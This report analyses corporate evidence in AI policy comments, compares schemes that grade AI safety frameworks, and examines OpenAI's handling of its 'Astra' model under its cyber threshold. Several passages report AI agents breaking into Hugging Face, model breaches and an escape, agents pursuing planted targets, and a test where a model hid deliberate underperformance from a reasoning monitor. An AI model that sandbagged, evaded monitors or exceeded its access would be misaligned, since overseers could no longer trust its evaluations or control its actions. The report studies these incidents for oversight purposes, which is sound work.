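If companies wanted evidence-based rules, one might expect them to supply a lot of evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments sent to American federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI policy. They used a language model to extract the sources cited, and compared comments of equal length.

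Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, and only private individuals cited fewer. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Businesses also relied mostly on websites, citing about six for every research article.

Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. Their data can't establish a motive. They counted citations without examining their purpose, and a company may know a great deal about its own models that nobody has published. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited 1.7 times as many sources as the companies did. The findings also weaken the common fear that companies influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical material, since the companies didn't do so in these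 comments.

About 42 per cent of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed when the comment arrived. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Much of the research on recent models is available only as preprints, but some of them contain errors that reviewers would have corrected, so an agency needs its own staff to appraise them.

### When waiting is the better choice

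A calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a regulator can require a safeguard now, or wait two years for a study that will show whether a danger is real. The regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real. If it is, there is a 10 per cent chance of an accident within the two years, and the safeguard would prevent half of such accidents. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.1 by 0.5 gives 0.01, so the expected damage from waiting is 1 per cent of the damage from an accident.

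Acting now also has a cost. Companies would spend £40 million on the safeguard over the two years. There is an 80 per cent chance that the danger isn't real, and if it isn't, there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody repeals the rule, which would waste another £200 million. That adds 0.8 × 0.5 × £200 million, or £80 million, so the expected cost of acting is £120 million.

| | Accident costs £2 billion | Accident costs £100 billion |
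|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of acting now | £120 million | £120 million |
| Expected cost of waiting | £20 million | £1 billion |
| Better choice | Wait | Act |

Acting and waiting cost the same if the accident would cost £12 billion. The result also depends on how likely the danger is to be real. Even if the accident would cost £100 billion, waiting is better if that chance is below about 3 per cent. Two careful experts could easily put it at 1 and 5 per cent, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show which of them is better calibrated. This uncertainty is the strength of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. But a regulator who refuses to estimate the chance still has to act or wait, and waiting makes sense only if the chance or the damage is fairly small.

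The calculation also overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that the study will give an answer. If companies don't disclose their incidents, the regulator may know no more after two years than it does now, even though people will have been exposed to the risk in the meantime.

Information is worth most when the choice is close. In the example of the £12 billion accident, acting and waiting both have an expected cost of £120 million. If the regulator could learn today whether the danger was real, it would require the £40 million safeguard only in the 20 per cent of cases where it was. The expected cost would fall to £8 million, so the answer would be worth up to £112 million. A duty to report incidents wouldn't settle the question at once, but it could be worthwhile even if it cost companies tens of millions of pounds. It would be worth much less if each company could decide for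 itself what counts as an incident.

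## How AI safety frameworks are graded today

Outside researchers grade AI safety frameworks much as appraisers grade medical guidelines with AGREE II, by comparing a document with a list of things it should contain. The marks are low. Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, got 34 per cent in one recent grading and a C+ in another. Such marks could mean that the companies manage risk badly or that the graders expect too much, depending on how the graders arrive at them.

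### Letter grades for seven criteria

The rubric by Alaga and colleagues has seven criteria. Two concern whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Credibility is how good the reasons are for the choice of threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards, and robustness is how well the framework allows for mistakes and surprises. Three concern whether the company will follow it: how feasible the commitments are, how likely staff are to comply, and whether the people responsible have enough resources and independence. The last two are transparency and outside scrutiny. Graders use a list of 21 indicators to apply the criteria. They give the framework a separate grade from A to F on each criterion, and the rubric assigns no weights.

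The credibility criterion bears most directly on evidence. Graders consider whether a clear causal account explains how the company's measures would keep risks down, whether experiments or case studies support that account, and whether relevant experts find it believable. Alaga and colleagues rank expert agreement below empirical evidence because experts may be biased, though they accept that scientific evidence will often not exist yet. They also keep credibility separate from common practice, so a company could adopt every recommended measure and still deserve a low grade if the measures aren't good enough. They suggest that the ideal framework might even rule out training any of the most capable models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

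The letter grades are hard to apply because each one combines results with effort. A D means that a framework has major areas for improvement and that the company's effort doesn't match the stakes. If a small company has worked as hard as the stakes demand but its framework still has major gaps, its effort fits a B and its results fit a D, and there is no rule for choosing between them. Feasibility can also conflict with credibility, since a company that promises only what it already does will find its promises easy to keep. The rubric's creators warn that graders will have to make many judgement calls and that the criteria are probably not equally important.

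"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" proposes applying its rubric through a survey of experts, a Delphi study or an audit. An audit seems best for the criteria on whether a company will follow its framework. For example, one indicator is whether the product team can interfere with the safety team's work. A grader would struggle to learn this from a published document, but an auditor could read confidential papers and interview staff.

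Nobody seems to have tried any of these methods. The proposal grades only five invented frameworks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describe the proposal as a set of criteria that has not been applied. The rubric's questions are the most searching of any scheme here, but nobody knows whether two graders would give the same framework the same letter grades.

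### Sixty-five weighted criteria

Stelling and colleagues did grade real frameworks. They carried out the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, and covered twelve companies that had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish frameworks. Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four dimensions, which count equally:

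- Risk identification covers how the company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and the thresholds and safeguards that should keep it within that limit.
- Risk treatment covers security, protection against misuse, measures against loss of control, and later monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks that staff follow the rules.

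For each criterion, a company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 50 means it covers the subject reasonably well but with important gaps. A statement that the company "may" do something scores lower than a statement that it will.

| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
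| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 per cent. These figures are from the March 2026 revision. The first version, from December 2025, had a top score of 35 per cent and the same lowest score. According to the revision, Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the grading had closed, so its score of 34 per cent applies to the earlier framework.

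The order at the top of the table is uncertain because a later passage in the paper gives OpenAI 39 per cent for governance instead of 35. The higher figure would raise its overall score to 34 per cent, level with Anthropic.

Some individual results are more useful than the totals. No company scored above 10 per cent for open-ended testing meant to uncover new kinds of risk. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, and nine scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk. The companies could fix the last two shortcomings without new science.

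Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It is 51 per cent (52 in the first version), nearly three times the median, and they take this as a sign that higher scores are feasible. The true ceiling must be higher. They give a ceiling of 28 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, which is OpenAI's own score. But within that category, OpenAI got only 10 per cent for stating how secure a model must be at each level of danger, while the Emirati company G42 got 90. A company that combined the best of both would therefore score above 28 per cent.

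A ceiling based on companies' promises may still be too high. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that those companies may face less pressure to keep their promises. Less pressure makes it easier to publish an ambitious document.

### From a sentence to a score

One criterion covers whether a company has stated, at least qualitatively, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta got 75 per cent because it lists catastrophic outcomes that it must strive to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50 per cent because it gives figures for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars of damage) but sets no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

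The graders then combine this criterion with related ones into a score for setting a risk tolerance, which was 13 per cent for xAI and 22 per cent for Meta. Giving this criterion a weight of about 26 per cent reproduces both scores. xAI's 50 per cent on the criterion contributes 13 points, which is its whole score if it got nothing for the related criteria. Meta's 75 per cent contributes 19.5 points, and its 10 per cent on a criterion about probability adds another 2.6 if that criterion has the same weight.

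Suppose that setting a tolerance makes up half of the dimension on risk analysis and evaluation. xAI's 13 per cent then adds 6.5 points to its score for the dimension. Since the dimension is a quarter of the total, this contributes about 1.6 of xAI's 16 points overall. If xAI wrote a limit for loss of control and rose from 50 to 75 on the criterion, its overall score would go up by about 0.8 points.

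This judgement is debatable, though a single judgement has little effect on the overall score. Meta lists the disasters it wants to prevent but doesn't state how likely they could become before it would stop. Its list is compatible with accepting a one in ten chance of disaster or one in a million. A strict grader might reasonably put xAI, which at least gave numbers, above Meta. Over 65 criteria, differences like this would partly cancel out, but consistent strictness would not. A grader who always gave 25 where a colleague gave 50 would halve the score.

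Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was for managing risk. Other weights would change the ranking. If governance didn't count, OpenAI would lead with 33 per cent, Anthropic would have 29, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth.

### A report card for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July, using evidence up to 3 June. Its staff gathered material on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies in the domains they knew, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

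Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, just below the 2.7 needed for a B−. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the results table but a C+ in the text. The table seems right, because a C+ starts at 2.3. Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The domain on safety frameworks has four indicators, which match SaferAI's four dimensions. The table compares the results for the five companies that appear in both gradings.

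| | SaferAI score | Index grade for frameworks | Index grade overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The other four companies in the index have not published a framework. Three of them, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had signed the same Chinese industry commitments, but DeepSeek got an F for frameworks and the other two got a D−, which the Future of Life Institute attributes to their dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published a framework with numerical limits on harm, scored only one step higher than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A grade in this domain therefore depends on more than what a framework contains.

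The reviewers' comments are more informative than the letter grades because they identify specific problems that a company could respond to. The reviewers point out that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, that it is unclear who makes the decisions at Google DeepMind, and that xAI's thresholds are in effect not binding because no one has a defined authority to act on them.

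### Words, practice and results

SaferAI's graders judged only the text of the frameworks. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual public report on its tests. Breaking that commitment didn't lower its score. A company that does careful work but writes little about it would score too low. Stelling and colleagues concede both points, and add that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company can score well for having capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

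The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer to measuring what companies do in practice. Its domain on risk assessment covers tests that companies have carried out, and its domain on current harms covers safety benchmarks and reported incidents. The institute also surveyed the companies, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. But it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true.

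Incidents disclosed in July provided a rough check on the grades. OpenAI had ranked first for risk assessment, based on evidence up to early June. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic, which ranked first overall in both gradings, disclosed three breaches by its models the same month. These incidents don't make the grades worthless, because both companies run very capable agents and made the incidents public. A company with worse grades might have had similar incidents without noticing.

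The written comments were a better warning than the letter grades. The Future of Life Institute had reported that OpenAI's external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of such use beforehand. The attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, though during a test of hacking ability rather than everyday use.

### What supports a threshold

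SaferAI also grades companies on how well they justify where they put their thresholds. Its criterion is whether a company justifies its claim that a given safeguard, applied at a given level of ability, would keep the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50 per cent, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less.

Google DeepMind's justification is mostly reasoning. The company argues, for example, that someone who stole a model able to speed up AI research could use it to build more powerful models, so such a model needs much stronger security. This argument is sensible, but it is expert opinion, with no data to show how much stronger the security has to be. A company can therefore earn half marks on this criterion without any measurements.

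The index reviewers complained that companies rarely give numerical thresholds, which leaves the public unsure what test result would trigger stronger safeguards. Publishing numbers would help the public know this, but not whether the thresholds are in the right place, since a company can choose a precise number as arbitrarily as a vague phrase.

Only the rubric by Alaga and colleagues explicitly covers experiments and case studies. Its indicator on expert opinion covers whether experts agree, but there is no separate question about what they have observed.

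### How far the graders agree

Nobody can calculate how closely the graders agreed in either of the two schemes that have results. At SaferAI, one researcher gave the first scores for three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the four discussed their differences until few remained. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them, but they do not report how much the graders differed at the start.

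The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and publishes only the averages. Two Bs and two Ds average to a C, just as four Cs do, although in the first case the reviewers disagree about whether the company is doing fairly well or badly.

The two schemes rank the five companies similarly, putting nine of the ten possible pairs in the same order. The exception is Meta and Google DeepMind, which were one point apart in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta describes its threats and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind hedges more of its commitments. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers safety research and other evidence, had given Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

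This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The index reviewers chose their own grades, but they used SaferAI's indicators and evidence based partly on material SaferAI had supplied. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also revised their frameworks between the two gradings, so the two gradings didn't always cover the same document.

### The graders' interests

SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and then ranked it third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in footnotes. G42 got 90 per cent for its management risk committee, where no other company got more than 25, and 90 per cent for committing to annual external audits. Even if the graders were unbiased, G42's rank partly reflects who advised it, because advisers who know the criteria will naturally help a client meet them.

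SaferAI also wrote the 65 criteria, in an earlier paper, and three of that paper's six authors were among the six people who worked on the grading. As further support, Stelling and colleagues cite the 2023 survey of what experts wanted from AI developers. Two of the people who ran that survey also co-wrote the letter-grade rubric. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field this small, but they make the schemes less independent than three separate publications would suggest.

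The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but some have strong public positions. One leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and another initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. They may well know the subject better than a neutral outsider, but they may also grade more severely. Two of the index's indicators have less to do with safety than with politics or cooperation with the institute: whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and whether it filled in the institute's own survey. Both belong to the domain on information sharing, so they don't affect the grades for frameworks.

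### Whether older industries are the wrong yardstick

A company with a low score could object that the graders are using the wrong standard. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to learn from accidents. An airline can estimate how often an engine fails because similar engines have flown for millions of hours, but AI developers have no such record of catastrophes. If a company set a numerical limit on risk, it might not be able to tell whether it was within the limit. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field.

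Some companies make a similar argument in their own frameworks. Google DeepMind sets no level of acceptable risk for models that might act against their developers' intentions, because it regards its thresholds for them as exploratory. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself because it considers research into these dangers still too immature.

One reply is that dangerous industries also set limits before accidents happen. Alaga and colleagues mention a method from the nuclear industry, in which a company lists worst-case scenarios and checks whether its protections would be adequate for each. But nuclear engineers can draw on physics and on tests of pumps and steel, and an AI developer can't predict a new model's behavior in the same way. The nuclear example is therefore a good reason to expect companies to plan for disasters in advance, but a weaker reason to expect them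 to prove that the plans will work.

Stelling and colleagues argue that the objection is a reason for developers to plan ahead even more carefully. Some AI disasters could be irreversible, so developers may not get the chance to learn from accidents as older industries did. This is a sound argument for caution, although in making it they concede that the older industries' practices grew out of accidents. They also cite a study of how drivers control their speed in fog as their source for that history, which doesn't support it.

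The objection matters more for some criteria than for others. A company doesn't need an accident record to appoint a risk officer, protect whistleblowers or hire an auditor, yet the median score for governance was only 20 per cent. A company can also say how much risk it would accept without knowing how much it is running, because that is a value judgement that accident data can't settle. SaferAI's example of a proper limit is a less than 1 per cent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage.

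Showing that the company stays within the limit is much harder, and the objection is strong here. It also applies to measures against loss of control, where the median score was 6 per cent and nobody yet knows which measures would work. In both cases a low score is better evidence about the state of the science than about whether one company is more careless than another.

These difficulties don't explain most of the low marks. If the graders dropped the dimension on risk analysis and evaluation, which depends most on estimates that nobody can make well, Anthropic's score would rise from 34 to 39 per cent and the median from 18 to 19.

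A stronger version of the objection, which doesn't rely on accident records, is that a risk officer or an audit committee may be useful in a bank without making an AI company safer. Stelling and colleagues suggest that raising the typical framework to the peer ceiling could improve safety substantially, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk. They also accept that managing AI risk well may require methods that don't exist yet. Testing their assumption would require comparing each company's score with its later incidents, which companies would have to report in a comparable way.

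## What a fair appraisal of an AI safety framework would check

A fair appraisal of an AI safety framework would separate what the company neglected from what nobody yet knows how to do. The medical appraisal tools are a good starting point, because a company could answer many of their questions well even with little evidence.

### Six checks

The checks below adapt questions from AGREE II, GRADE and guidance on Delphi studies. The combination is this report's own proposal, and nobody has tested whether two appraisers using it would get the same results.

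1. Basis: does the company state whether each commitment rests on measurements, on what its experts have observed, or only on their judgement?
2. Search: did it look for evidence, including incidents at its own and other companies, and publish what it found?
3. Authorship: who wrote and approved the framework, and what do they stand to gain from it?
4. Threshold: can an outsider tell from test results whether a model has crossed each threshold, and does crossing it require a definite action?
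5. Revision: does the company record each change and give its reasons?
6. Compliance: is there proof that the company did what it promised?

Scarce evidence excuses some failures on these checks but not others.

| Check | What scarce evidence excuses | What it doesn't excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Relying on judgement alone | Not labelling it as judgement |
| Search | Finding little | Not looking, or hiding known incidents |
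| Authorship | Nothing | Leaving out the authors' interests |
| Threshold | A rough or provisional threshold | Having no plan for an unclear test result |
| Revision | Frequent changes | Changes without reasons |
| Compliance | Not knowing whether a safeguard would prevent a catastrophe | Not being able to show that the safeguard was in place |

An appraiser could answer each check with "yes", "partly" or "no" and a short explanation. Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a company that is open about its authors' interests but breaks its main promise could then come out as average. AGREE II advises against a total score for the same reason.

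### Labelling the basis of a threshold

A single threshold often combines measurement with judgement, so each part needs its own label. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 56 per cent on a set of virology questions. OpenAI treats a score of 31 per cent as a sign that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The 31 per cent figure comes from a study of 36 virologists, about a fifth of whom scored higher.

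The number is therefore a measurement, but its connection to weapons is a hypothesis. OpenAI supposes that learning laboratory skills, including troubleshooting experiments, is one of the main obstacles for a novice. That is plausible, though the laboratory trial with 2025 chatbots gave some reason to doubt that good answers lead to good laboratory work. A fair label would be "score measured in 36 virologists, link to weapons based on expert judgement".

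OpenAI has less evidence for its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with entirely new threats. In one test, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package their genetic material. On the advice of internal and external experts, OpenAI "preliminarily" uses a correlation of 0.6 between predictions and laboratory results as its warning level. This warning level would probably fall in the Semmelweis Framework's lowest class. It still passes the basis check, because OpenAI states that experts chose the number and that it may change.

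### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is a useful case for the other checks because the company has now decided that a model crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks of every severity on them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

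The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

OpenAI described what happened next in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

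| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Astra may meet the threshold | Reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted the large run |
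| 1 September | Astra meets the threshold, and its safeguards are sufficient for release | Announced limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September | No change | Released Astra |

The evidence improved a good deal during those weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI cited several days of internal tests and some expert assessments, but gave no scores and didn't identify the experts. This evidence was thin, although OpenAI would have had less reason to exaggerate when announcing a precaution than when announcing that a model was safe.

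On 1 September, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led exercises, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

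These results are impressive, but they don't quite match the framework's definition, which refers to "many" critical systems. The public evidence from the expert exercises covers one browser and one operating system. OpenAI seems to have inferred the rest. Stretching the evidence in this direction is safer because the designation triggers more safeguards.

Later evidence makes the inference more believable. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a specialised model, released to selected customers in November, helped produce working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. But this was a different model and researchers were using it, so the result doesn't show what Astra could do alone.

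### Whether OpenAI did what its framework required

OpenAI's framework used the word "halt", but the company did not halt all development of Astra. It paused the work that didn't meet its new security rules and continued some smaller training runs. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company as slowing development, as its framework required, but slowing is a weaker requirement than halting.

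The two-week pause isn't clear evidence of compliance either. OpenAI dates it to the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The earlier August statement gives both the attack and Astra's possible Critical ability as reasons for the slowdown. The company might have paused even if its framework had contained no cyber threshold.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. "Cannot rule out" differs from "has reached", and OpenAI's framework has no rule for a model whose test results are still unclear, except that its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can ask for more research. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that the company forecasts will become Critical, and Astra got them. By 1 September, when OpenAI made the designation, it could argue that its new controls met the Critical standard, so it no longer had to halt.

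A critic could reply that OpenAI's August and September announcements describe many controls, including encryption of the model and isolation from the internet, but don't identify a standard that those controls had to meet. The company also restarted its largest run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. An outsider can't tell whether it set a standard first and then met it, or decided afterwards that what it had done was enough.

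OpenAI therefore gets a "partly" on the threshold check. Unlike many frameworks, its framework ties the threshold to a definite action, but "many" systems could mean five or fifty, and there was no standard for ending the halt. Scarce evidence justifies some vagueness about what a future model might do, but not the lack of a rule for unclear results, which OpenAI could have written in 2025 without testing anything.

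The same problem affects the safeguards. The framework requires the company to choose a measure and a passing score for each one. In tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as automatic filters and account monitoring. But *Path to Astra* gives only the results and not the score Astra had to reach, so readers can't tell whether 91.5 per cent was a pass.

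On the search check, OpenAI made good use of one incident. It took the hardest tasks from the test in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding computer system. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after these targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how this test related to the model's training, and warned that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. It would have been better to include the warning from the start, but a dated correction satisfies the revision check. However, OpenAI did worse at disclosing its evidence than at using it if California is right that the company left most of its incidents out of its public reports.

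Some of the August commitments are precise enough for an auditor to check. For example, OpenAI wrote that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor could pick 50 such alerts and measure how long the teams took to rule out each one or pause the activity. If California is right about the two hours of training after the escape on 20 September, and the alert was of this kind, OpenAI missed its deadline by about an hour and a half.

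### Who writes the rules

OpenAI's framework describes an advisory committee called the Safety Advisory Group, leaders who make the decisions and a board committee that oversees them. All of them belong to an organisation that earns money from releasing models. The Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion, but it doesn't have to. The main text doesn't name the people who wrote the framework.

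The company's interest is easiest to see in a clause on competitors. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. This is sensible in one respect, since safeguards on one model do less good when attackers can use another. OpenAI must first judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. But the company would benefit commercially from the change and would itself judge whether the conditions hold. An appraiser should point this out without assuming that the clause is wrong.

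Independent experts drafted the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with many other participants. People who don't have a model to release have less reason to add exceptions that benefit themselves, but they also know less about unreleased models. Having many participants doesn't by itself make a document independent if some of them will have to follow it.

According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can sign the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, but it must still give the EU's AI Office its own framework that meets the Code's criteria. Outsiders decide what the framework must cover, and the company fills in the details. This seems better than leaving everything to either side, provided that the AI Office has staff who can recognize when a company has chosen a threshold for its own convenience.

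### Telling learning from loosening

Suppose a swimming pool cuts its lifeguards from three to two. The manager may have found from ten years of rescue records that the third lifeguard couldn't see the deep end, and moved the other two to better positions. Or she may want to save a salary. The new rota looks the same in both cases, so parents would need to see her reasons and the records to tell which it was.

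Readers of AI safety frameworks have this problem whenever a company revises one. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause. A company can defend such a change by arguing that if it stops alone, less careful competitors will overtake it and nobody will be safer. Critics can reply that a pause pledge only matters when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage, so dropping it as competition gets fiercer removes it just when it might be needed. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained that its commitment to scaling AI safely hadn't changed. That may be true of its intentions, but outsiders can only hold a company to the promises it has made.

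Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They note that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish adaptation from weakening. A log helps, but any company can write a plausible reason, so a reader should also look for things that are harder to fake:

- The company can point to a test result or an incident since the last version that made the old rule look wrong.
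- It made the change before it knew which of its models the old rule would have held back.
- It replaced the old commitment with something that does the same job.

OpenAI's revisions give mixed results. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, allowed the company to continue developing a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "high" or lower, and to release it only if that risk was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and classified models by ability instead of remaining risk. It allows OpenAI to release even a Critical model once the company judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

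According to the 2025 change log, OpenAI made the change because the two lower levels weren't involved in the practical work. It did so almost 16 months before its first warning about Astra, when it stated that it had no Critical models, so it probably wasn't trying to get a particular model approved. The revision is also clearer because it separates ability from remaining risk. Most of the revision looks like learning, but the limit on remaining risk looks looser. The older version required a rating of that risk, and "sufficiently" is a vaguer limit than "medium".

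OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and it applied the 2025 definition to Astra on 1 September. The next revision will be harder to judge because the company has learned a lot since 2025 but also now knows which models a stricter rule would delay. People outside the company should therefore review the new text before it takes effect.

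### Safety cases

When there are no accident statistics, a company can still set out its reasoning in a safety case, which others can then challenge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has three parts, illustrated here with a hypothetical AI agent that books meeting rooms.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can't send confidential files outside the company. |
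| Argument | It can act only through the booking form, which accepts only a room, a date and a time. |
| Evidence | The form's settings, a list of the agent's permissions, and 3,000 failed attempts by testers to make it send a file. |

The 3,000 failures on their own would be compatible with a success rate of one in 1,000. The claim is stronger than that because the form has nowhere to put a file. Suppose a reviewer opens the form and finds a box for notes that the system emails to guests. The agent could copy a confidential file into the box, so the argument would fail, and the reviewer would have found the flaw before any file leaked.

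Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments about advanced AI. A company may argue that the model can't do the dangerous thing, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. OpenAI's framework already listed such claims in 2025, including that a model can't cause the harm because it has no access to the means, as with the booking agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) included safety cases among the company's new procedures.

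The main objection to safety cases is that their writers usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Someone who hopes to launch the booking agent will look for reasons why it is safe and may never open the form. Readers who check each step of the argument can easily miss a danger it leaves out, and a neat layout may make weak evidence look more convincing. The best remedy is probably to pay someone else to argue that the system is unsafe, and to publish both arguments.

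AI safety frameworks are also harder to appraise because the model may be able to distort the evidence. OpenAI concluded that Astra doesn't reach the Critical level in biology because it crossed the threshold on none of four tests. This argument fails if a model can do badly on purpose without anyone noticing. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do this by telling it to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

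The researchers had told Astra to cheat, so this isn't evidence that it cheated on the biology tests. But OpenAI accepts that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform secretly. A good safety case would have to state this limitation next to the biology results. It would also need support that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as limits on what users can ask the model to do.

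### Comparing frameworks with risk management standards

Some of these checks are ordinary practice in other industries. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The standards included ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation; a version of it for AI; and a standard for medical devices.

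The largest gap they found was between what a model can do and how much risk it poses. The standards define risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, or have organisations measure both. The frameworks mostly set thresholds for capability, and rarely explain how a test result translates into a likelihood of harm. It is also unclear whether the same level represents the same risk in different fields. OpenAI's Critical levels for biology and cyberattacks share a name and a general definition, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they are equally dangerous.

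Aviation provides an example of an explicit link. The industry limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. AI companies have too little evidence to be that precise, but they should still state roughly how likely they think a harm is and how unsure they are. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks tended not to mention the limits of knowledge when describing their risks, although the standards call for them to do so.

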